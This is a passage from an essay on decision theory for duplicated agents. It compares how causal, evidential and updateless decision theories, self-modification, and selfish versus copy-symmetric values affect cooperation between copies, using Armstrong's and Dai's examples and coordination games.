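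The traveller may have reasoned the same way on the same day and modified herself identically. If so, each treated the other's decision as fixed, so both adopted a rule of taking against the other, and both get 1 unit. The self-modified agent still treats every copy that split off before the modification as CDT would.

The modification gives the woman a reason to cooperate only if it causes the other party's act, so a resemblance that arises afterwards isn't enough. Wednesday's twins meet this condition because both inherit the rewritten rule. Suppose instead that the woman rewrites herself and then spends a summer with a friend, and the two come to think alike about every problem they discuss. Her modification gives her no reason to cooperate with the friend unless the friend's behaviour depends on it, for example because the friend can tell that she has rewritten herself and responds to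 that.

The modification preserves values in the same selective way. Wednesday's twins care about each other because Tuesday's woman cared about both of them. She had stopped caring about the traveller once they parted, and she had no reason to start again. Binding can stop an agent's concern from narrowing further, but a forward-selfish follower of CDT won't use it to undo narrowing that has already happened.

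### What a common ancestor would want

The woman who existed before Monday's copying would have wanted all her successors to give to one another, including the traveller and the twins. Armstrong made a similar general argument three years before his post on selfishness. He imagined a mystical brand, X, that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with every other bearer of X, but doesn't compel them to cooperate with bearers of a rival brand, Y. He wrote that, from a causal point of view, an agent offered the brand should clearly refuse it, but a common ancestor of the agents would want them to take every cooperation brand they could get.

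This is the difference between the morning and the evening in the two-rooms example, although Armstrong was writing about agents who don't interact. A copy that accepts the brand will lose 1 unit by giving to another bearer, without changing what the other copy does. An ancestor who could brand both copies would gain 2 units.

His "clearly no" depends on the copies being unable to respond to each other's brands. Suppose instead that each copy can see whether the other is branded, and that a branded copy gives to other branded copies and takes from unbranded ones. A copy that accepts the brand then gets 2 against a branded copy and 1 against an unbranded one, while a copy that refuses gets 1 in both cases. Even a forward-selfish follower of CDT would accept a visible brand, just as it would sign an enforceable contract.

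The ancestor might also want to refuse some brands, because strangers may bear them too. When both players have buttons, a descendant who meets a stranger with the same brand gets 2 units instead of 1, so the brand helps. When only one player has buttons, a descendant with the brand gives up 1 unit for someone the ancestor doesn't value if the descendant is the chooser, and gains 2 units if the stranger is. If her descendants are the choosers in more than two-thirds of such meetings, she would prefer them not to have the brand.

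Since no mystical brands exist, Armstrong proposed that agents that can precommit could reach the same result through their beliefs about each other. He defined a linking as a restriction on two agents' possible joint decisions, and called it self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. Suppose both copies believe that they will press the same button. Each then expects 2 units for giving and 1 for taking, so both give and the belief is true. If both believe that they will press different buttons, each expects 0 for giving and 3 for taking, so both take and the belief is false.

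CDT also fits this scheme. Armstrong noted that one can see it as accepting a different self-confirming linking, on which the other agent will maximise its utility as if the two decisions were independent. Two copies who both believe this will both take, and neither will find evidence that it was wrong. A copy therefore can't learn from its experience in the rooms which linking to accept. An ancestor who could install one of these beliefs in both copies would choose the first, for the same reason she would hire the engineer.

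Some duplicates have no ancestor, as when a machine creates two identical people from nothing. Armstrong argued that this makes no difference, because the history of a problem is irrelevant if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. He imagined someone who has forgotten everything before the experiment and can pay to recover her memories while she decides. Paying seems pointless. The argument may persuade copies who share a goal, and Armstrong used it for them. A selfish copy that follows CDT can reply that an imaginary ancestor has not bound it, though a real one might have.

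### Should one stop one's values from narrowing?

In a 2022 comment on Christiano's essay about the copies and the bell, Dai wrote that once the technology exists, Christiano's earlier self could modify his brain so that his future selves keep caring about both copies. Dai asked whether Christiano would do this and whether he should.

Christiano answered that an agent would want to resolve, if possible, to keep caring about its copies even after learning which copy it is. But he thought it was generally unclear whether an agent should modify itself to prevent its preferences from changing, unless doing so was very easy, because its decisions are related in complicated ways to those of its past and future copies. He also did not think the agent would particularly want to return to the values it had before earlier changes.

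Christiano made an exception for changes whose direction is random. If an agent's preferences are going to turn into either A or B at random, he thought it would be worth giving something up to have them turn into a suitably weighted mixture of the two. After a duplication, A is concern for the copy in one city and B is concern for the copy in the other. An equal mixture is concern for both, which the agent had to begin with. The argument for the mixture is therefore also an argument for keeping the old values, and Christiano thought this made the case for preventing this change unusually strong. In the two rooms, copies with the mixed values both give, and each gets 2 units instead of 1.

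Another participant thought Christiano had put too much weight on trades that benefit both sides, since copies that follow EDT and are similar enough can already make them. The main further gain from fixed values would be one-way transfers, from copies with a good opportunity to help to copies that can benefit from help. The figures above support this for copies that follow EDT, because binding gains their ancestor nothing when both copies have buttons and 1 unit when only one does. For copies that follow CDT, binding changes the outcome in both games.

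Another objection in the same discussion was that an agent comes close to brainwashing its successors if it accepts that they are distinct people but fixes their values anyway. Christiano agreed that an agent should generally respect its successors' values, much as it respects those of other agents, but replied that in cases like this the agent's present values are a reasonable compromise among its possible successors.

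Whether the copies have grounds for complaint depends on the game. When both have buttons, each bound copy gets 2 units instead of the 1 it would have had unbound, so it is better off by its old forward-selfish standard. When only one copy has buttons, that copy gets nothing when it could have had 1 unit. It can't say that the binding was good for it, only that nobody knew of any reason, before the copying, to favour one future copy over the other.

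### Agents with no reason to bind themselves

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport look for conditions under which an agent does not want to modify itself. They treat an agent's life as a series of moments at which it makes decisions. An earlier self trusts a later one if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify that later self. A set of properties tiles if earlier selves trust later ones, even when the available modifications could remove those properties. They note that CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem.

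Their first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the later of Dai's two versions of updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy in a single calculation. The theorem assumes fairness, meaning that a policy's utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing, so any policy that includes self-modification has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it may be indifferent.

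In the two-room case, the theorem implies that an updateless agent with the ancestor's utility function would pay nothing for the engineer's work. A policy of giving in both rooms leads to the same gifts whether or not the engineer disconnects the buttons. The CDT ancestor would pay up to 2 units because she can't count on her successors to follow such a policy on their own.

The three researchers find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, so the agent never has to trust its earlier or later selves. A realistic agent would have to do new work in each situation, and its earlier self couldn't predict exactly what it would decide.

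They therefore turn to Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, which chooses each action separately and can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability *g*, and treats that choice as independent, it expects 10*g* dollars from green and 5(1 − *g*) dollars from red. It presses red if *g* is below ⅓, and may end up with $5 when it could have had $10. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself to follow UDT 1.1.

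One of their theorems about UDT 1.0 rules out these traps by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good as the action the agent would take. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, since the agent trusts itself only because it already believes its decisions are good.

Their other main theorem lets the agent reason about later choices without knowing what they will be. It makes five assumptions:

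- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to one observation only, and can't force further modifications.
- A self-modification is worth exactly as much as the same behaviour without it.
- The agent expects its best response to one observation to remain best when it also chooses well, without modifying itself, in response to another.
- It knows that it will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0.
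- It doesn't underestimate how good the action chosen by its own procedure will be.

They compare the last assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. They also call the limits on self-modification severe and the theorems mathematical sketches. The theorems don't deal adequately with agents that need time to work out the consequences of their beliefs. Such an agent's earliest beliefs may be almost arbitrary, so a policy that looked best to it at the start may be a poor guide later.

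The theorems' most important assumption for duplicates, which they don't list, is that the same utility function evaluates the agent's response to every observation. A forward-selfish copy's utility function depends on the room it wakes in, so the theorems don't show that its ancestor would trust it. They can apply to copies with copy-symmetric utility. They don't cover Dai's third design for a selfish agent, even if it is updateless in every other respect, because that agent stops counting others as soon as their observations differ from its own.

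## Does updateless decision theory remove the rivalry?

An ancestor who follows CDT has to arrange her successors' gifts before the copying. Under UDT she could leave the choice to them, because each copy would work out in the morning which policy looked best the night before. Whether the copies give the gifts depends on what they value. UDT requires the utility function to stay the same after copying, which is hard to reconcile with selfishness.

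### The procedure

*Towards a New Decision Theory* describes the agent as a program, *S*. Its input, *X*, contains all its memories and sensory data, and it has to return an output, *Y*. The world is a larger program that runs *S* at one or more points. The agent has a list of world programs that it cares about and a utility function over their execution histories, which are complete records of what happens when they run. It chooses in three steps:

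1. It finds every point at which the world programs run *S* with input *X*.
2. For each possible output, it estimates how the programs would run if *S* returned that output at all of these points.
3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

The second step may need mathematics that the agent can't do exactly. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition" would supply the probabilities, but didn't specify how it would work.

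The agent uses its input to find the points where its choice matters, but not to revise the probability of any world program. Dai illustrated this with counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it expects only to lose $100 by paying. A UDT agent still counts both outcomes. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that pays ends with $5,050 on average, while one that refuses ends with $100. Paying is worthwhile even with a poor predictor, as long as the predictor is more than one percentage point more likely to predict payment if the agent would pay than if it would refuse.

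The same steps apply to the two rooms. Suppose the copies have the ancestor's utility function, *w*₁ + *w*₂, and a coin decides which copy gets the buttons in the one-sided game.

| Game | Policy | Units for the two copies | Value from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy chooses | The chooser gives | 0 for the chooser, 2 for the other | 2 |
| One copy chooses | The chooser takes | 1 for the chooser, 0 for the other | 1 |
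| Both choose | Both give | 2, 2 | 4 |
| Both choose | Only room 1 gives | 0, 3 | 3 |
| Both choose | Only room 2 gives | 3, 0 | 3 |
| Both choose | Both take | 1, 1 | 2 |

If both copies have buttons and the rooms look alike, the world program runs *S* twice with the same input, so both copies act the same way and mixed policies are impossible. If the rooms have numbers on the walls, the inputs differ and the agent has to choose a policy that covers both, but giving is still best in every version.

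*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) sums up the theory as "You're all your copies at once", and adds that this holds until you learn which copy you are. The phrase fits copies in identical rooms. In the one-sided game, however, the copy with the buttons knows which copy it is. It still gives under UDT, but would take under evidential decision theory.

### Why a selfish copy might give

The table assumes that each copy values both. Under UDT a copy that values only one of them can also give, and some algebra shows when. The welfare of copy 1 splits into two parts:

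*w*₁ = ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂) + ½(*w*₁ − *w*₂)

The copies have the same interest in the sum and exactly opposite interests in the difference. Armstrong similarly described one kind of selfish agent as an even mixture of an agent that values both copies and an agent at odds with its copy.

When both copies have buttons and must act alike, the difference between their payoffs is always zero, so a selfish copy gets half the sum, which is 2 if both give and 1 if both take. When only one copy has buttons, the difference is −2 for a chooser who gives and +1 for a chooser who takes, with the signs reversed for the recipient. If each copy was equally likely to become the chooser, these differences average to zero under the prior, and a selfish copy's expected payoff is again half the sum, which is 1 for giving and ½ for taking.

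Suppose the copies are Jack and Roger, and that Jack values only Jack's welfare and Roger only Roger's. A coin toss after the copying assigns the buttons to Jack. He gives if he evaluates policies from before the toss and expects that Roger would have followed the same policy had the coin fallen the other way. But if everyone knew from the start that Jack would have the buttons, a policy of giving is worth 0 to him and a policy of taking is worth 1, so he takes, even under UDT. The result therefore depends on how far back the prior goes as well as on the utility function. Even a prior from before the split does not help Roger if Jack values only Jack's welfare and the prior already specifies that Jack will be the chooser.

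### Nothing in the history is marked "me"

Ordinary selfishness is concern for oneself, rather than for a person called Jack, and Dai's procedure can't represent it. Its utility function ranks execution histories, and a history in which two copies wake up in two rooms doesn't mark either of them as "me".

Dai came to see this as a serious problem for UDT. He argued that two copies of a UDT agent would weigh copy 1 against copy 2 in the same way, whereas each copy of a typical selfish human would care more about itself. In 2023 he listed this conflict among the open problems in decision theory, and wrote that UDT "solves" the instability of indexical values only by assuming that the agent has no such values.

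The weights don't have to be equal, as Dai pointed out, but they must stay fixed whatever the agent observes. Suppose both copies give *w*₁ a weight of 0.8 and *w*₂ a weight of 0.2. Both then want the copy in room 2 to give and the copy in room 1 to take, because this is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, compared with 2 if both give. The copy in room 2 ends up with nothing, but its own values favour this outcome. With these payoffs, both copies give only if neither *w*₁ nor *w*₂ has more than two-thirds of the weight. A fixed utility function therefore removes the copies' disagreement about what should happen, but it can leave one much worse off than the other.

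A defender of functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, objected that values come from the utility function, not the decision theory. He noted that followers of functional decision theory cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, even though neither twin cares about the other. The person he was answering replied that he had meant cases in which one copy makes itself worse off to benefit others, unlike the twins' case. The two buttons are consistent with both positions. When both copies have buttons, a shared way of reasoning is enough to let selfish copies give. When one copy knows it is the chooser, it gives only if its utility function still gives weight to the recipient, or to the recipient it might have been.

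One participant in these discussions proposed translating selfish values into a form UDT can use by writing one version of the indexical utility function for each copy that might be "me" and adding the versions together. For the two rooms, this gives *w*₁ + *w*₂, the function the forward-selfish ancestor already had. He thought a selfish agent in a simple world would want to commit to UDT with the translated function, but he found messier worlds more confusing, because two agents the function doesn't distinguish may still decide differently.

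An agent that makes the translation after the split gets a different result. The copy in room 1 could adopt UDT with a utility function that counts only *w*₁. If it knows that it alone has the buttons, and its function ignores any self who might have been in the other room, it takes. Dai saw nothing wrong with the construction, but said that someone who adopted it would be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way. For example, if the copy fixes its concern on the particular body in room 1 and a machine duplicates it again a year later, the newest copy would work for the older body's welfare, not its own.

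Dai also admitted he had no answer to a person who has made no binding commitment, cares only about herself, and concludes that the selfish act is rational for her. He thought answering her would require showing that her values are mistaken.

### Three ways to build a selfish agent

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai examines the same conflict by using counterfactual mugging to test whether each of his three selfish agents would want to change its own design. An agent that refuses to pay after seeing how the coin landed would have wanted, before the toss, to be one that pays.

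| What the agent values | Pays after seeing heads | Gives when it knows it is the only chooser | Self-endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own perceptions | No | No | No |
| Whoever fits a fixed description | Yes | Yes, if both copies fit equally well | Yes |
| Whoever has made the same observations | No | No | No |

Dai's example of a perception-based agent is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its inputs. Commenters questioned whether anyone could say what AIXI would do here. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the worlds it considers can contain it, and one commenter concluded that it cannot understand the idea of having a copy. Dai answered with a simpler agent that considers only two worlds, one for each result of the coin toss, and gives each a probability of ½. Once this agent learns that it is in the world where the predictor asks for money, it gives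 the other world a probability of zero, so paying looks like a pure loss.

An agent with a fixed description of itself doesn't have this problem, since nothing it observes changes what it values. How it treats a duplicate depends on the description's wording. If the description mentions character and memories, both copies fit it and both give. If it mentions a particular body, only one copy fits, and the other works for that copy's benefit. Either way, the copies rank the outcomes alike. Dai thought this design could not describe humans, because nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain.

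The agent that narrows its concern follows a variant of UDT and still fails. Once it sees that it has the buttons, it stops caring about the other copy or the self who might have been the recipient, so it takes. When both copies have buttons, it may still give, because it can expect the other copy to reason the same way and give it 2 units.

Dai expected an AI of this type to turn itself into an agent with a fixed utility function that preserves whatever it values at that moment. If it does so the night before the copying, its successors share its concern for both copies, and they give. If each copy does so after seeing its room number, each preserves a concern for itself alone. The copies are then self-endorsing, and they remain rivals whenever one of them has something to give and nothing to gain. An agent's approval of its own future selves is therefore no guarantee that it will cooperate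 with its twin. (Whether such an agent should preserve its narrowed values or return to the earlier ones is a further question, which Dai left open.)

Armstrong reached a similar view of selfishness by studying bets between copies. He wrote that selfishness "is not a stable concept", because agents that can change their definition of it have a motive to do so.

### One coupon, two selfish agents

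Armstrong's 2014 post gives an example in which two selfish agents with fixed utility functions both reason from the prior but disagree about what to buy. A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, and on tails it creates two, in separate rooms. Nobody knows how the coin fell or how many people exist. The machine offers each person a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should a selfish person pay for it?

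The two possible people, Jack and Roger, differ only in their names, which they don't know. Each is equally likely to be the one created on heads. The coupon costs £*x*, and we assume that both people make the same decision, so on tails both buy it or neither does. The table gives the value of buying under two versions of Jack's utility function. Refusing is worth 0 in every case.

| What happens | Probability | Jack values only Jack | Jack values his closest counterpart |
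|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and only Jack exists | ¼ | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, and only Roger exists | ¼ | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, and both exist | ½ | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected utility | | 0.5 − 0.75*x* | 0.5 − *x* |
| Buys if the price is below | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

At a price of 60p, one Jack expects to gain 5p and buys, while the other expects to lose 10p and refuses.

The two versions of Jack differ only when the coin lands heads and the machine creates Roger. The Jack who buys at 60p thinks that he doesn't exist in that case, so he doesn't care about Roger's loss. The other Jack sees no real difference between "I exist alone" and "an exact copy of me exists alone". Armstrong asked whether anyone would treat a friend differently on hearing that the friend was a perfect copy and that the original had never existed. If the coin lands tails, Jack himself exists, and neither version of him cares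 about Roger.

Armstrong calls these attitudes physical and psychological selfishness. Physical selfishness follows the continuity of a body, while psychological selfishness follows a mind, wherever it is. His 2014 post connects them with views of personal identity. A psychologically selfish person would willingly step into a teleporter that scans her, builds a copy far away and destroys the original, while a physically selfish person might refuse. The post also compares psychological selfishness with the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that a person continues as whoever is her closest continuer.

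Each attitude is consistent because it assigns a value to every outcome in every possible world, including worlds that never come about. The value of zero for worlds without Jack is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the decision here because buying a coupon can't change whether Jack exists. It would matter if a choice did change that, as a commenter pointed out and Armstrong agreed. Both attitudes also lead to the same choices when there are no copies, so we can't use everyday experience to choose between them.

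Both versions of Jack give tails a probability of ½ and differ only in what they value. Their two prices resemble a disagreement about probability because someone who bets on her own payoff alone would pay up to £2/3 if she thought tails had a 2/3 chance, and up to £1/2 if she thought it had an even chance.

The example also complicates the proposal to translate selfishness into a sum over copies. In the two rooms, adding the copies' welfare leads to the same decisions as averaging it, because there are always two copies, but here the number of people depends on the coin. An agent that adds everyone's gains expects ½(−*x*) + ½(2 − 2*x*) = 1 − 1.5*x* and buys below £2/3, as the physically selfish Jack does. An agent that averages them expects 0.5 − *x* and buys below £1/2, as the psychologically selfish Jack does. An agent that wants to turn its selfishness into a fixed utility function therefore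 has to choose between adding and averaging, and its selfishness doesn't determine which.

### An objection to the lower price

A commenter called lackofcheese argued that something was wrong with an agent that pays only £1/2. His example was an agent that values its own happiness, averaged over everyone it could be, given what it knows. Before it learns its name, it pays up to £1/2. If it learns that it is Jack, it stops counting the case in which only Roger exists. It then weighs a ¼ chance of losing *x* against a ½ chance of gaining 1 − *x*, so its limit rises to £2/3. The limit would also rise to £2/3 if it learned that it was Roger. The agent knows this in advance, yet it refuses to pay 55p for a coupon until it learns its name.

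Armstrong first replied that the oddity came from naive causal reasoning and would vanish once the agent treated the two people's decisions as linked. This reply works for the psychologically selfish Jack. When he learns his name, he still cares about Roger in the world where only Roger exists. His limit rises to £2/3 if he treats Roger's decision as separate, because he then no longer counts Roger's purchase against his own. If he treats the decisions as linked, he still expects 0.5 − *x*, and his limit stays at £1/2.

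Lackofcheese answered that linking did not help the agent he had described. Under UDT an agent sometimes accepts a loss so that a counterfactual self can gain more, as in counterfactual mugging, but here nobody gains. Jack, once he knows his name, wants both people to buy at 55p, and Roger would want the same if he knew his own name.

Armstrong eventually traced the fault to the agent's utility function. On tails, the agent averages over the people it might be. On heads, it ignores the world in which it doesn't exist, as a physically selfish agent does, but only after it knows which world that is. Until then, it gives full weight to a heads world that contains "Jack or Roger". No utility function over states of the world can do this, because an even chance of two outcomes must be worth their average. If Jack's loss counts as −*x* and Roger's as 0, the average is −*x*/2, not −*x*. With that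 correction, the agent pays up to £2/3 from the start.

So the objection works against an agent whose values change when it learns its name, much as those of Dai's narrowing agent do, but not against psychological selfishness. Lackofcheese accepted that his target was one particular kind of utility function, though he remained sceptical of the reasons for paying only £1/2. He also asked why anyone should care about a lookalike only in worlds where she is missing, and what she should do if two people resembled her equally. Armstrong replied that no "should" was involved, since he was describing values that someone might hold. He thought many people would already disown a duplicate who joined a silly religion and would put their efforts into the duplicate they approved of.

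### When the copies are not exact

All of these calculations assume that the copies decide alike, but how much that matters depends on what the copies value. In the two rooms, copies that both value *w*₁ + *w*₂ give even if they have diverged. Selfish copies give only if they still decide alike, because the 2 units each hopes for come from the other copy.

Copies that run the same program on different inputs, such as different memories, can still follow one policy that covers both inputs. *Towards a New Decision Theory* also allows for programs that are only partly linked to *S*, such as one that agrees with *S* on only some inputs, or one that returns only the first part of *S*'s output. The agent then has to estimate how its choice bears on the other program's behaviour, but the theory offers no method for this.

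Unequal computing power is harder to deal with. Suppose two copies must both press the same button, red or green. Red gives each of them 1 unit. Green gives each of them 2 or nothing, depending on the result of a long calculation. One copy has a year, enough to finish the calculation, but the other has only a minute. If the copy with a minute presses red because it can't tell whether green is safe, the other must press red too, and its extra time is wasted. To coordinate, each copy has to keep track of how much the other can compute.

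One critic of UDT took such cases as a sign that the theory approaches coordination in the wrong way. He wrote that relying on identical reasoning is like using identical agents to get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. He suggested that copies should share a fixed definition of their values but be free to reason differently, and should coordinate as unrelated agents do. Someone replied that cooperation between unrelated agents seemed possible, but that nobody had shown it could be achieved so generally. The critic said he was confused about how to define values that would stay fixed in this way.

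Small differences in taste preserve more of the link between the agents' decisions. Armstrong adapted the coupon example to agents who put all their money into a shared cause and would therefore pay up to £2/3 each. Each agent has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5p more. Below £2/3 both agents buy, and above about 72p neither does, so at those prices they can safely assume that they will decide alike. Between £2/3 and about 72p, they can't. If both assumed it, an agent who liked the colour would buy and one who didn't would refuse. If neither assumes it, they do decide alike, since both refuse to buy when an agent who ignores the other's purchase would pay at most about 55p.

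Differences in position cause another difficulty. Exact copies in matching positions can't expect to gain at each other's expense, so they have nothing to bargain over. If one copy stands to gain more from an agreement than the other, they may disagree about how to divide the benefit. Armstrong called this a negotiation rather than a simple decision, and assumed that the agents had already agreed how to divide the gains. UDT doesn't provide a way to do this for copies whose values have diverged.

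A similar design does not guarantee a link either. The discussion below Dai's 2009 essay describes a case where two people each build an AI system to play a single prisoner's dilemma against the other's system, with both programs hidden. Each person wants points only for her own system. If defecting is rational for the two people, each should build a system that defects, even if that means adding an exception to an otherwise updateless program. The commenter who raised the case suggested doing whatever one's creator would have wanted, a rule that would need no exceptions. The copies in the two rooms have an ancestor as the nearest thing to a creator, and she wanted them to give, whereas the two AI systems have different creators, each of whom wanted her own system to win.

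### When identical copies must act differently

Exact similarity helps copies when they should do the same thing but hinders them when they should do different things. In an example Dai found in 2010, two copies, numbered 1 and 2, each choose between options A and B. They get $10 each if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

A single policy that uses the copies' numbers solves the problem. Copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, for a total of $20. The reverse assignment is just as good, so the copies also need to settle on the same one. They will if they run the same program and it breaks ties in a fixed way. Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, can miss this solution, which is why he replaced it with UDT 1.1. A commenter replied that UDT 1.0 also succeeds if copy 1 believes that choosing A is correlated with success and copy 2 believes the same of B. That is true, but the procedure doesn't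 specify how the copies would come to have these matching beliefs.

If the numbers are removed and the copies are in rooms that look exactly alike, any rule without a random element makes both choose the same option, so they get nothing. Letting them talk doesn't help, because each can predict the message it will receive by working out what it would send.

Chance can separate them. If each copy tosses its own coin and chooses A on heads and B on tails, they differ half the time, for an expected total of $10. They can do much better by combining chance with messages:

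1. Each copy tosses a coin *n* times and writes the results as a string of zeros and ones, which it reads as a number.
2. They exchange numbers. The copy with the smaller number chooses A, and the copy with the larger number chooses B.
3. If the numbers are equal, each copy tosses once more and chooses accordingly.

The numbers match with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the final toss then fails half the time. With ten tosses each, the copies fail once in 2,048 attempts, and their expected total is about $19.99. The tosses have to be independent, because two copies of a computer program that generate "random" numbers from the same starting value will produce the same string every time.

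The method also relies on honest reports. Suppose option B now pays $15 and option A pays $5, again only if the copies choose differently. Copies that value *w*₁ + *w*₂ don't mind which of them gets the larger sum, so neither has a reason to lie about its number. A forward-selfish copy that follows CDT and expects an honest report from the other gains by claiming the highest possible number. If both copies do this, their numbers are always equal, so they are back to a single coin toss, with an expected total of $10.

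## Does it help to value all copies equally?

Armstrong's third repair keeps CDT and changes only the copies' values, giving them copy-symmetric utility, which means that each copy values all copies equally. The repair works in both versions of the two-rooms game because each copy then gives whenever its gift raises the copies' total payoff.

With the buttons, a copy can value the other's welfare less than its own and still give. If it gives the other's welfare a weight of *s* relative to its own, giving subtracts 1 and adds 2*s*, so it gives when *s* is above ½. Other games require more concern for the other copy. In the prison example from *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests that silence becomes dominant if Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, the two serve 2 years in total when Twinky is silent and 10 when she confesses. But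 if the clone confesses, they serve 10 years in total either way. So if Twinky expects a confession, equal concern gives her no reason to stay silent, and with slightly less concern she would confess too.

### When a shared goal is not enough

Suppose the copies' buttons are now marked "left" and "right". Each copy gets 10 units if both press left, 1 if both press right, and nothing if they press different buttons. If a copy that values both equally thinks the other will press left with probability *p*, it expects a total of 20*p* from left and 2(1 − *p*) from right, so it presses left only if *p* is above 1/11. A selfish copy compares 10*p* with 1 − *p*, which gives the same threshold. Valuing the other copy doesn't change the choice, because the two always receive the same amount.

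The copies may inherit a bad expectation. If their ancestor has spent years among people who press right, each copy expects the other to press right, so it presses right too. Both expectations prove correct, but together the copies get 2 units when they could have had 20.

In 1980 the philosopher Donald Regan used a similar game to argue against act utilitarianism, the view that one should always choose the act with the best consequences for everyone. The essay *Co-operative Utilitarianism* describes his example, in which two agents, Whiff and Poof, produce 10 units if both push a button, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. When neither pushes, each has done the best it could given what the other did, but together they produce 4 units less than they could have. Regan wanted an "adaptable" theory, whose followers always produce the best results they can as a group, given how everyone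 else behaves. He proved that a theory can't be adaptable if it specifies only which acts agents should choose.

In his own theory, each agent decides by first identifying the others who are willing and able to cooperate, and then doing its part in the best plan for that group. Two copies that follow this procedure, and recognise that they both do, press left. If one copy knows the other will press right regardless, it presses right too.

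Hayward (2023) objects in *Doing Our Best* that act utilitarianism has agents merely react to the world as they find it, although their moral reasons partly shape that world. The objection is especially strong for duplicates, because each copy takes the other copies' behaviour as given even though it comes from reasoning just like its own.

Under UDT, the copies compare a policy of pressing left, worth 20, with a policy of pressing right, worth 2, and press left. An ancestor whose successors follow CDT can get the same result by resolving to press left, because a copy that expects the other to keep the resolution wants to keep it too. Resolving to give was useless when the copies were selfish, because each gained by breaking the resolution.

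Shared values do make a good plan stable once everyone expects it. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) concerns games in which all players are interchangeable and receive the same payoff. If no small change to the strategy they share would improve it, that strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Unfortunately, always pressing right also meets this condition. If both copies switch from that to pressing left 5 per cent of the time, their expected total falls from 2 to about 1.86.

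A commenter on Schwarz's review described a case in which CDT seems to fail even though everyone has the same goal. Three identical autopilots each issue a command, and a circuit obeys the majority. Each autopilot can work out that the other two will agree, so its command will make no difference. Its command matters only if the other two disagree, which means one has failed, and then the safest course is to land at the nearest airport. If all three plan for that case, the plane lands early on every flight.

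Schwarz replied that this was a poor design and that each autopilot should decide as if the others weren't there. He then considered three human pilots who vote based on the same data. He agreed that, intuitively, they should vote to continue, as EDT recommends, and that CDT seems to tell them to vote to divert. He called this perplexing at first glance.

CDT could still let the pilots continue. Suppose, for example, that continuing is worth 10 if all three pilots are sound and 0 if one is impaired, while diverting is always worth 6. There is a 2 per cent chance that one of a pilot's two colleagues is impaired and votes at random. A sound pilot who is certain that her sound colleagues will vote to continue should vote to divert, because her vote matters only if her colleagues split, and they split only if one is impaired. But if each sound pilot votes to divert about 0.8 per cent of the time,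 two sound colleagues may also split by chance. Voting to continue and voting to divert then have about the same expected value, and the plane almost always continues. No pilot gains by changing her own strategy, but this is also true when they all vote to divert.

### Adding or averaging

Adding up the copies' welfare and averaging it lead to the same choices when the number of copies is fixed, but can lead to different ones when the agent chooses how many copies to make.

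| What the ancestor can create | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One copy with 3 units | 3 | 3 |
| Two copies with 2 units each | 4 | 2 |
| Ten copies with 1 unit each | 10 | 1 |

An ancestor that adds up its copies' welfare makes ten copies, while one that averages it makes only one. Adding can favour very large numbers of very poor copies. If *n* copies share 12 units of resources equally, and each one's welfare is the square root of its share, their total welfare is √(12*n*). This rises from 3.5 for one copy to 35 for a hundred, but each of the hundred has a welfare of only 0.35. Averaging over living copies can favour destroying the worse-off ones. If two copies have welfare levels of 3 and 1, the agent would approve of painlessly destroying the second, because the average would rise from 2 to 3. Stability gives no reason to prefer either method, because under both the copies agree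 with each other and with their ancestor.

In the discussion below his 2014 post, Armstrong defended averaging with the example of a person whose mind runs as a program on several computers. The number of computers may change from moment to moment, but they always run exactly the same program. She will eat a chocolate bar and then stub her toe. Suppose the chocolate is worth 2 units and the stubbed toe −2. An agent that adds value across copies would pay to have ten computers running during the chocolate and one during the pain, which raises the total from 0 to 18. Armstrong asked whether she should pay for a change she could never detect. His critic thought she should at least pay for more copies if they were distinguishable.

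An agent that averages also has to decide whom to include in the average. Armstrong shows that the more bystanders it counts, the more it will pay for the coupon. The most it will pay is 50p with no bystanders, 57p with one and 65p with ten, rising towards £2/3, the most an agent that adds will pay.

Agents can also treat all copies alike without adding or averaging. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* describes an imagined economy of scanned human minds that run as software and often create short-lived copies of themselves. He suggests that such minds might care that at least one copy survives, and might come to see the clan of copies, rather than the individual, as morally important.

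Values of this kind don't always end the rivalry. Suppose each copy cares only about how well the best-off copy does. The best-off copy has 2 units if both give, but 3 if one takes while the other gives, so a copy that expects the other to give will take. If each copy instead cares only about the worst-off copy, the outcome is worth 2 when both give, 1 when both take and 0 otherwise. Choosing between the two buttons is then another coordination game, in which a copy that expects the other to take will also take.

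### Who counts as a copy?

Armstrong proposed in 2014 that one can write a theory of personal identity as a utility function that includes someone's welfare if and only if she is the same person under that theory. Suppose the copying machine leaves the ancestor's body in room 1 and builds a new body in room 2. The table shows what she would want if both people have buttons.

| Theory of identity | Her utility function | What she wants |
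|---|---|---|
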